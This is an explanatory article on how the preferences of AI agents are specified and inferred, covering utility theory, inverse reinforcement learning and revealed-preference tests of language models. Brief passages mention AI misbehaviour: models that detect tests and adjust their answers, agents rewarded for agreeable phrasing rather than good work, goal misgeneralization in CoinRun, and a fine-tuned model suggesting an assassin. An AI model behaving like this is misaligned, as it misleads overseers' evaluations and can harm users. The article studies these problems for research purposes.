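# How the preferences of learned AI agents are specified and inferred

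## What it means for a learned agent to have preferences

A learned agent is a system that makes choices based on training rather than hand-written rules. The most familiar examples are large language models, which learn from text and now carry out long tasks for users. Another example is an algorithm that learns from experience how much to bid in an auction. Such agents choose between suppliers, prices and sometimes tasks. Economists and philosophers describe patterns of choice as preferences, which they often represent with a utility function. This function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An outcome can be any option, including a state of the world, a task or a payoff.

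Anyone with the code for an older program could see what it preferred. A chess program of the 1980s, for example, contained a formula for scoring positions. Nobody writes such a formula for a learned agent. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that AI agents are optimizers but add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." To find out, researchers have mostly borrowed tools that economists and philosophers developed to study people.

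### Preferences and the order they give

The basic tool is a comparison between two options. An agent weakly prefers B to A if it ranks B at least as high as A. If it also ranks A at least as high as B, it is indifferent between them; if not, it strictly prefers B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two standard conditions on this relation:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, the agent ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A, or both.
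- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.

When the set of options is finite, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences if and only if both conditions hold. If they do, one can order the options from worst to best, with ties where the agent is indifferent, and use each option's position in the order as its utility.

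Ordinal utilities represent only the order in which an agent ranks outcomes. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 2 and 900, so averaging them is meaningless. Suppose one coin flip yields an outcome with utility 2 or 4, and another yields an outcome with utility 0 or 5. The first flip has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second flip's average to 5, above the first's.

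Completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, is harder to meet than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. But if an analyst treats every choice as a preference, any agent that is forced to choose will satisfy completeness. Researchers often instruct language models to reply with only "A" or "B", and a model will produce a full set of answers in that format whether or not it has a settled ranking of the options.

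### How lotteries measure strength of preference

A preference ordering leaves out how much an agent prefers one thing to another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to measure this by offering the agent gambles.

Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. An experimenter offers a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, then adjusts the probability until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

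Those two scales differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and any other scale that represents the traveller's preferences can differ from them only in those ways. Squaring the first set of numbers, for instance, would keep the order but put Bangkok at 9/16. The lottery would still be worth 3/4 on average, so the numbers would wrongly imply that the traveller prefers the lottery to Bangkok.

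All this assumes that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility, meaning the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when that assumption is safe. Besides completeness and transitivity, they required two things of preferences over lotteries:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery over A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
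- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it keeps that ranking when one mixes both with the same third option C in the same proportion.

Their theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all lotteries over them. An agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

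People break these conditions fairly predictably. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the 1950s. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If u is a person's utility function and u($0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Even for humans, then, we have to test whether an agent has a utility function in this sense.

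The theorem also gives no way to compare utilities between agents. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 3/4 even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. The same limit applies to comparing a language model with its user, or with another model.

### Choices that vary from one asking to the next

Unlike the agent considered so far, language models often answer the same question differently. Their answers shift with the wording of the question and the order of the options, and many models sample their output at random. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded how often a model chose one outcome over another. They presented the options in both orders to guard against position bias, a tendency to pick the first (or second) option regardless of what it is.

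A random utility model turns such frequencies into numbers. It treats each choice as a comparison between utilities that carry random noise, so the better option usually wins but not always. The simplest version is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities. If the utilities are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing either option. If it chooses A over B 73% of the time, the difference is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The related Thurstonian model instead draws each utility from a normal distribution.

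This makes the model testable. If the agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each utility gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the agent should pick A over C about 88% of the time. If it instead picks C over A 73% of the time, its preferences form a cycle. Without noise, no utilities can produce a cycle, because u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A). The Bradley–Terry model allows for noise but still cannot fit these frequencies, because each of the three gaps would have to be 1, while gaps around a loop must sum to zero. Its best fit gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, which is 23 percentage points below each observed frequency.

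The gap between two options' Bradley–Terry scores measures how reliably an agent chooses one over the other, relative to the noise in its choices. Lotteries instead measure what risks the agent will take, and the two measures can differ a lot. For example, someone who takes $11 over $10 every time has a huge gap by the Bradley–Terry formula but hardly cares about the extra dollar.

### Saying and choosing

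In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, with no reference to mental states, and so "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis." This is the origin of the idea of revealed preference, which is what an agent's actual choices imply that it prefers. In its simplest form, if an agent takes X from a set that also contained Y, the analyst counts X as at least as good as Y.

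Inferring preferences from choices requires describing the options in enough detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. When the only fruit left in the bowl is an apple, Erna takes nothing. When the bowl also holds an orange, Erna takes the apple. These choices seem inconsistent, because Erna first chose nothing over the apple and then the apple over nothing. They are consistent if taking the last piece of fruit counts as a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange. Someone studying a language model has to guess which such details matter to its preferences.

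A stated preference is what an agent says it would choose or value when nothing follows from the answer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, notes that people's stated preferences lean toward ideals and socially acceptable replies. The distinction is awkward to apply to models because their statements and many of their choices are both just text, so the two differ only in whether anything follows from them. Mazeika and colleagues mainly used stated preferences. They gave a model two descriptions of the world and asked which it preferred, and nothing followed from its answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose.

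*Alignment Revisited* uses "revealed" differently, to describe a model's decisions in detailed scenarios as opposed to the general principles it professes. By the definition above, a decision in an imaginary scenario is still a stated preference, though it may well predict behavior better than a professed principle does.

The format of the questions can also create or hide a gap between a model's stated principles and its decisions, so a measurement of that gap is hard to interpret without knowing the format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models' abstract value rankings with their forced choices in scenarios. The two agreed substantially more when models could answer neutrally on the abstract questions. When models could also answer neutrally in the scenarios, the correlation fell to about zero or below, because many of them kept replying "Depends" or "Equal Preference".

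### What "its utility function" could refer to

Suppose a company trains a language model to book travel, using customers' ratings as the score. A user asks it for the cheapest flight that arrives before noon. "This agent's utility function" could mean at least five things.

One candidate for an agent's preferences is its reward function, the score its developer used in training. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents on such scores, encourages this view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a split between economists, who try to recover unknown preferences from data, and engineers, who typically take the objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. But an agent may learn a different objective from the one an engineer wrote down, since agreeable phrasing might earn a booking agent high ratings as reliably as good bookings do.

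An agent's preferences can also be defined as the function that best describes its choices. For an agent that books travel, one could observe ten thousand bookings and fit utilities for price, comfort and arrival time. Functionalist philosophers, who identify mental states by the roles they play, would count such preferences as real if the best explanation of the agent's behavior requires them. However, a function can fit every recorded choice and still fail to predict choices of a new kind.

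A utility function might also be represented inside the agent. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for one in two openly available models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between two tasks at a time and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

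A probe could score well just by detecting a task's topic, so the researchers also intervened on Gemma's activations, adding the probe's direction for one task and subtracting it for the other. As the added amount went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the task it was added to rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect on its choices. This is good evidence that Gemma contains something that works like a value signal when it chooses between tasks. The signal is not a utility function for everything the model does, and what it favors changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona.

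An agent's statements about its own preferences are also evidence, but they may be unreliable. Our booking model may say that it cares only about the customer's convenience merely because training rewarded sentences of that kind. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which compares models' words with their behavior, lists reasons to doubt such statements: models may lack any drive to be truthful, training may teach them to be evasive, and they can sometimes tell when they are being tested and adjust.

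Finally, the declared utility function is the one the user gave the agent to pursue. A user who asks for the cheapest flight before noon has not said that they would hate two overnight layovers. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing contracts, where nobody can list the right action for every circumstance in advance. An instruction can therefore miss what the user wants, and the agent may also pursue something other than the instruction.

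Philosophers who ask whether language models have desires face some of the same alternatives. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split the question into one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories that require increasing amounts of internal structure and concludes that nearly all of them allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. That conclusion doesn't determine which numbers should represent those desires. Mazeika and colleagues and Gilg and colleagues both start with the function that best fits a model's answers or choices, because that is what they can measure, and then ask how it relates to the model's internals.

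### Why learned agents are hard cases

Economists have inferred human preferences for decades, so one might expect the methods to transfer easily. They run into trouble in several places.

The most obvious difficulty is opacity. A language model has billions of parameters or more. Its developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it with human ratings or written principles, and often add instructions that users never see. No one can currently determine a model's goals from all this, and guesses based on its training can be badly wrong. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes. When a user complained about a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin.

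A further problem is that learned agents have no obvious common currency. With people, economists can ask how much someone would pay, which puts flights, haircuts and clean air on one scale. Money also gives the classic argument for transitivity its force. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each improvement, can trade A for C, C for B and B for A. The collector ends up with the original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this "money pump" works only if there is always some loss of money that the agent will accept for each trade. A language model has nothing to spend money on, so a dollar figure in its answer may reflect what it has read about prices and not any sacrifice it would make. (If it is trading with its user's money, of course, the user can still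 be pumped dry.)

An agent's preferences can change because its beliefs change or because its underlying evaluations do. A person who leaves the umbrella at home after hearing a good forecast has the same tastes as before. More training can change a learned agent's evaluations, and a new prompt can change which ones it acts on. Hadfield and Koh also consider an agent that deliberately adopts new preferences for tomorrow because doing so serves its current ones. Change is easy to mistake for incoherence. If a model picks A over B and B over C in March, and C over A after an update in April, the pooled data contain a cycle, even though the model's preferences may never have been cyclic at any one time.

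How much these problems matter depends on why someone wants to know an agent's preferences. Someone who only wants to predict the agent needs just a function that fits its choices, as long as it keeps fitting in new situations. This condition matters in markets, where Hadfield and Koh warn that slight differences between human and AI behavior can grow once many agents interact. A developer who wants to correct an agent also needs to know what drives its choices, because training it to give better answers may leave that unchanged. A seller's agent that bargains with a buyer's agent has to work out how much the buyer's side wants the deal, and the buyer may have deliberately sent an agent that wants it less than the buyer does.

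## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and what behaviour cannot show

Comparing outcomes two at a time works when an experimenter can choose the questions. Often, though, the only evidence is a record of what an agent did, such as a car's route through a city or a program's moves in a game. Most steps in such a record matter because of what they lead to, so an observer can't infer a preference from each step separately. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring rewards that would explain a whole sequence of actions. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it.

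The inferred reward function does not have to be one that anyone used to train the agent. It describes an agent much as a utility function does, except that it assigns a number to each step, and these numbers add up over time. As Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an engineer who only wants a robot to imitate an expert can use any reward that produces good imitation, but someone who wants to know what the expert is trying to achieve needs the true reward.

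### From a policy to a set of rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for a Markov decision process. This is a model of an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each state that an action might lead to. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible. The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, assumes that the policy is optimal, and looks for the rewards:

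1. Write the value of each state as the total discounted reward the agent would collect from there by following its policy. The rewards are still unknowns in this expression.
2. For every action the agent passed up, require that taking it once and then returning to the policy would be no better. If no single departure helps, no other policy is better either.
3. Keep every reward function that meets all these conditions.
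4. Pick one of them by some further rule, such as choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive from its depot straight to a customer or stop at a charger on the way. The trip ends at the customer, γ is 0.9, and the robot always stops at the charger. Step 2 then requires only that the reward for reaching the charger, plus 0.9 times the reward for going on to the customer, be at least the reward for driving straight to the customer, and many reward functions meet this condition.

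| Reward function | Depot to charger | Charger to customer | Depot to customer | Total via charger | Total direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 18 | −10 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| C | −900 | 1,010 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero reward makes every route equally good, so it fits stopping at the charger and every other policy too. The margin rule in step 4 is partly meant to avoid such uninformative answers.

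B and C come from A by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For B, Φ is 20 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the charger adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 20, which is also worth 18 at the depot after one step of discounting, so the two changes cancel. The same happens on any route through any environment. Each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and rescaling are the only changes that always preserve the optimal policy. Measuring a utility function with lotteries leaves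 only its unit and zero point undetermined, but here Φ can be any number at each state.

These differences affect what the robot does if it can also wait at the charger for as long as it likes, with no reward for waiting. Under A it still drives on to the customer, because that earns 10, but under B it never reaches the customer, because leaving the charger gives a reward of −10 and waiting gives 0. An observer who watched the robot in this second setting could therefore tell A from B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general framework for this effect, which earlier researchers had found when they combined behaviour from several tasks.

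An agent's mistakes can also help identify its reward function. Many methods assume Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to long-run values. If β is 1, a robot with reward A stops at the charger 98% of the time, and one with zero reward stops half the time. The frequencies rule out the zero reward, which perfect behaviour could not do, but they can't separate A, B and C because all three predict 98%.

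### An agent that may not be rational

All of these inferences assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

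Our robot could have reward A and plan well. It could also have the reverse of A and plan as badly as possible. With every sign flipped, the charger route is worth −9 and the direct route −5, so the robot takes the charger route because it is worse. Or the robot could have no reward and a planner that always outputs "stop at the charger". Any reward fits any behaviour, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does what the agent was observed to do.

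Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Any planner and reward that explain an agent's policy can be turned into a description of that policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Three absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description, which puts them among the simplest available: the planner that ignores rewards, an agent that greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does anyway, and an agent that greedily minimises a reward of −1 for doing the same.

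The same reasoning applies to the true explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes an agent's real goals from their exact opposite. More observation doesn't help, because the argument holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. Watching the robot in a second setting distinguished A from B, but a perfectly bad planner with the reverse of A would also behave the same as a good planner with A in that setting.

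The argument depends partly on how simplicity is defined. Program length varies with the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like flipping a sign, have short programs, which seems a mild requirement. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity favour the true explanation.

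A weaker part of the argument is the conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the absurd ones. The support offered for it is that a sensible explanation needs a lot of detail. For instance, it must account for the fact that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that cultures disagree about what counts as rational. The conjecture is less plausible for a chess program, whose behaviour can be explained very briefly as searching ahead and maximising the chance of winning. Even there, the absurd explanation can copy the same search and relabel its output as a reflex. The two explanations would then be roughly equal in simplicity, which is enough for the main result.

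### What extra assumptions can do

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. In their view, people could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone.

A poker hand shows how a single action can fit opposite goals. Alice holds a full house, and only an unlikely four of a kind would beat it, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. Seeing how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which goal she has, but only to an observer who assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

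Looking inside the agent also adds information. If Alice were a program, one version would calculate the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour, and anyone who read the code could tell which was running. But the reader would have to know what the variables stand for. Gilg and colleagues faced a similar problem in interpreting their probe.

Most researchers assume a model of decision-making, such as Boltzmann rationality. Others estimate specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences. Any such model will be somewhat wrong, so researchers need to know how much a small error in it distorts the inferred preferences.

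Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the standard models of how behaviour depends on reward. Inference that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error in that assumption. Inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality is more robust. As long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies, however the agent's mistakes are distributed. Getting the rationality parameter β wrong is also harmless, since it only rescales the inferred rewards and doesn't change how they rank policies.

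Errors about how the robot discounts future reward are far more serious. Suppose the robot has reward C and a discount factor of 0.89. The charger route is then worth −900 + 0.89 × 1,010 = −1.1, so the robot drives direct, which is worth 5. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates that the charger route is worth 9 under C and expects the robot to take it. The analyst therefore rejects the robot's actual reward because of an error of 0.01 in the discount factor.

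Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Most pairs lie near 0.5. They proved that in almost any environment, even a tiny error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward about that far from the true one, so it may be no closer than a reward picked at random.

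An observer's wrong beliefs about the environment cause similar errors. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid, where steering right may also carry it diagonally up or down. Two reward functions can both favour steering right on the slippery floor, while on a dry floor one favours moving right and the other favours moving left. Someone who watches the robot slide but believes the floor is dry may infer the opposite of its actual preference.

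These are worst-case results that rely on odd rewards. C adds up to only 9 by setting a penalty of 900 against a bonus of 1,010. If an analyst can rule out such rewards beforehand, small errors should usually do less damage, but the analyst must be right that the agent's true reward isn't one of them. In their later review of the field, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of decision-making caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. They also cite an attempt by Shah and colleagues (2019) to learn the model of decision-making from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties.

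Researchers have extensively studied how people discount future rewards, though their estimates vary widely. It is much less clear what discount factor, if any, a language model has.

### Two goals that look the same in training

The developer of a learned agent also knows the reward function used in training, which is further evidence of what the agent is after. But an agent can earn a lot of that reward while pursuing something else, as an experiment with a simple video game showed.

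In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents with a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents became good at getting there. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

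"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned exactly the same reward on every training level, so no analysis of the agent's successful runs on those levels could have shown which it had learned. Knowing the reward function would not have shown this either, because the agent had learned something other than the reward function. An agent might also learn to seek a high score for its own sake. Even saying that the CoinRun agent "wants to reach the end" may overstate what it learned. It might only have a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles, which would make it an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner without a reward.

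The problem was fairly easy to fix in this case. As Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels, the agents went wrong less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a follow-up that reproduced the result, found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning on the new levels also pursued the coin correctly, although it received no reward information there.

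These researchers knew which two goals to distinguish, but the developer of a language model has to guess which goals the model might have learned. A model rewarded for answers that people rate highly might have learned to be accurate or to sound confident. Unless some training questions reward one without the other, its training record will look the same either way.

### Recovering what a language model was trained for

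Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method could recover a known training objective, using two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

They first trained both models by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward from examples alone. Each training pair contained a non-toxic text, representing the model after training, and a toxic one, representing the model before. The reconstructed reward was a weighted sum of the base model's internal representation of a text. The researchers adjusted the weights until non-toxic texts scored higher than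 toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

The reconstructed rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the original classifier. Joselowitz and colleagues then used them to train models afresh. Reinforcement learning lowered the smaller model's measured probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the reconstructed one. The larger model's probability barely changed, going from 23.7% to 22.2% and 22.3% respectively.

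This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the examples were already sorted by toxicity, so the method did not have to identify toxicity as the property that mattered. A reward fitted to toxic and non-toxic sentences will distinguish them whether or not the model that supposedly wrote them has any preference between them. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which property to sort by.

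The 84% accuracy reported for the smaller model is also doubtful. According to an appendix, its reward correctly classified 99.2% of non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of toxic ones, which comes to about 75% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each.

The ambiguity also appeared in practice. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting to the smaller model. Eight of these functions classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers call this variety a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That makes sense for choosing a reward to train with, but it also means that the data are not enough to identify the model's objective.

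The method also failed when the original training had hardly changed the model. The reconstructed reward for the smaller model did no better than chance, and training with it made the model more toxic. An auditor could take such a failure as a sign that the original training hadn't worked, but would have to rule out having sorted by the wrong property.

Several later projects address parts of the problem. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single best reward, which shows an auditor how much remains uncertain. It covers helpfulness as well as toxicity. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on pairs of texts that the current reward gets wrong or can barely separate, because those pairs best show where candidate rewards differ. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues have a language model write the reward function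 as code that a person can check line by line. Their method explains demonstrations of tasks such as operating a phone, but it doesn't recover the language model's own objective.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce example texts, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives to a token equals a reward for that token plus a potential-shaping term. One can therefore calculate a reward for every token from the model's probabilities, but this reward has the same ambiguity that separated A from B.

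Every language model, however its developer trained it, is Boltzmann-rational for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities, just as every agent maximises a reward for doing whatever it does. Such a reward fits the model's text perfectly but does not show what the developer was training for, a problem that goes back to Armstrong and Mindermann. Finding that out requires further assumptions about which rewards are plausible, or new situations in which the candidate rewards would lead to different choices.

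## Testing language models on choices with budgets and money

Changing prices is an easy way to put an agent in new situations. Economists do this to test whether a single set of preferences could explain everything a person buys. More recently, they have given language models similar tests.

### The classic test

Suppose an agent spends a fixed budget on apples and oranges. Economists call each combination it could buy a bundle. If the agent buys bundle X when it could have afforded bundle Y, then X is "directly revealed preferred" to Y. The preference is strict if Y cost less than X, because the agent could have bought Y and spent the change on more fruit.

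The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that these preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. If a chain of purchases implies that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, then no purchase may imply a strict preference for Y over X. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys GARP if and only if all of them can be explained by a utility function that is continuous, concave, and always increases with more of either good. Concave means that extra units of a good never add more utility than earlier ones did. The theorem is useful because nobody has to guess the function's formula in advance.

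The following two purchases break GARP. In each pair of numbers, apples come first and oranges second.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Bundle passed up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |

The first purchase implies a strict preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4), and the second implies the reverse.

Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how serious such violations are. To calculate it, one multiplies every budget by the same fraction e and counts a bundle as passed up only if it fits within the reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which some well-behaved utility function explains the purchases, so an agent that obeys GARP scores 1.

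In the example, each budget shrinks to 10e. If e is above 0.8, the bundle that the agent passed up still costs less than the reduced budget, so the two strict preferences still contradict each other. At 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 8, the same as the cost of the passed-up bundle, so each purchase implies only a weak preference and the agent could be indifferent between the bundles. For example, its utility for a apples and b oranges could be the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. Both bundles then have a utility of 8, and no bundle within either reduced budget has more. The index is therefore 0.8. In effect, the agent spent 10 each time when it could have bought something it likes just as much for 8.

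### GPT-3.5 and its hundred points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model is now out of date, but the experiment is a good introduction to the method. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. Each pair of goods was either two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers calculated an index from each set of 25 tasks and repeated each set 100 times. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States.

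| Type of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on all four types of choice. The test wasn't too easy, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

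The last two columns show how much this depended on the format. The standard prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the scores fell sharply, even though every budget stayed the same. In the social tasks, the model even tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive. Its scores also fell when it had to pick one of eleven bundles instead of naming its own amounts. People's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues conjecture that when a format was unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

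### Reading preferences from output probabilities

Chen and colleagues could see only the model's answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also looked at how the answers arise. Before producing a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. It then turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

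Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the temperature τ sets how random the output is. This is a random utility model with logits as utilities. At a temperature of 1, the odds between two tokens follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If a model has to answer "A" or "B", the difference between the two logits is therefore the difference in utility, and anyone with access to the model's weights can compute it without asking the question repeatedly.

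This match holds for any language model and any question, so it is no evidence that a model has stable preferences. That depends on whether the utilities stay the same from one question to another. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models that answered without reasoning first, including Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. For the closed models, whose logits are mostly hidden, the researchers usually estimated probabilities by asking each question many times. They calculated six indices:

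| Index | What a score of 1 requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability falls on the permitted answers | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Pairwise choices among three portfolios never form a cycle | 0.857 to 1 |
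| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly but were easily swayed by how the portfolios were presented. When the two portfolios were identical, all five closed models scored below 0.08 on reflexivity, so they nearly always chose the same label. Five of the twelve models scored below 0.5 on the last index, where 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

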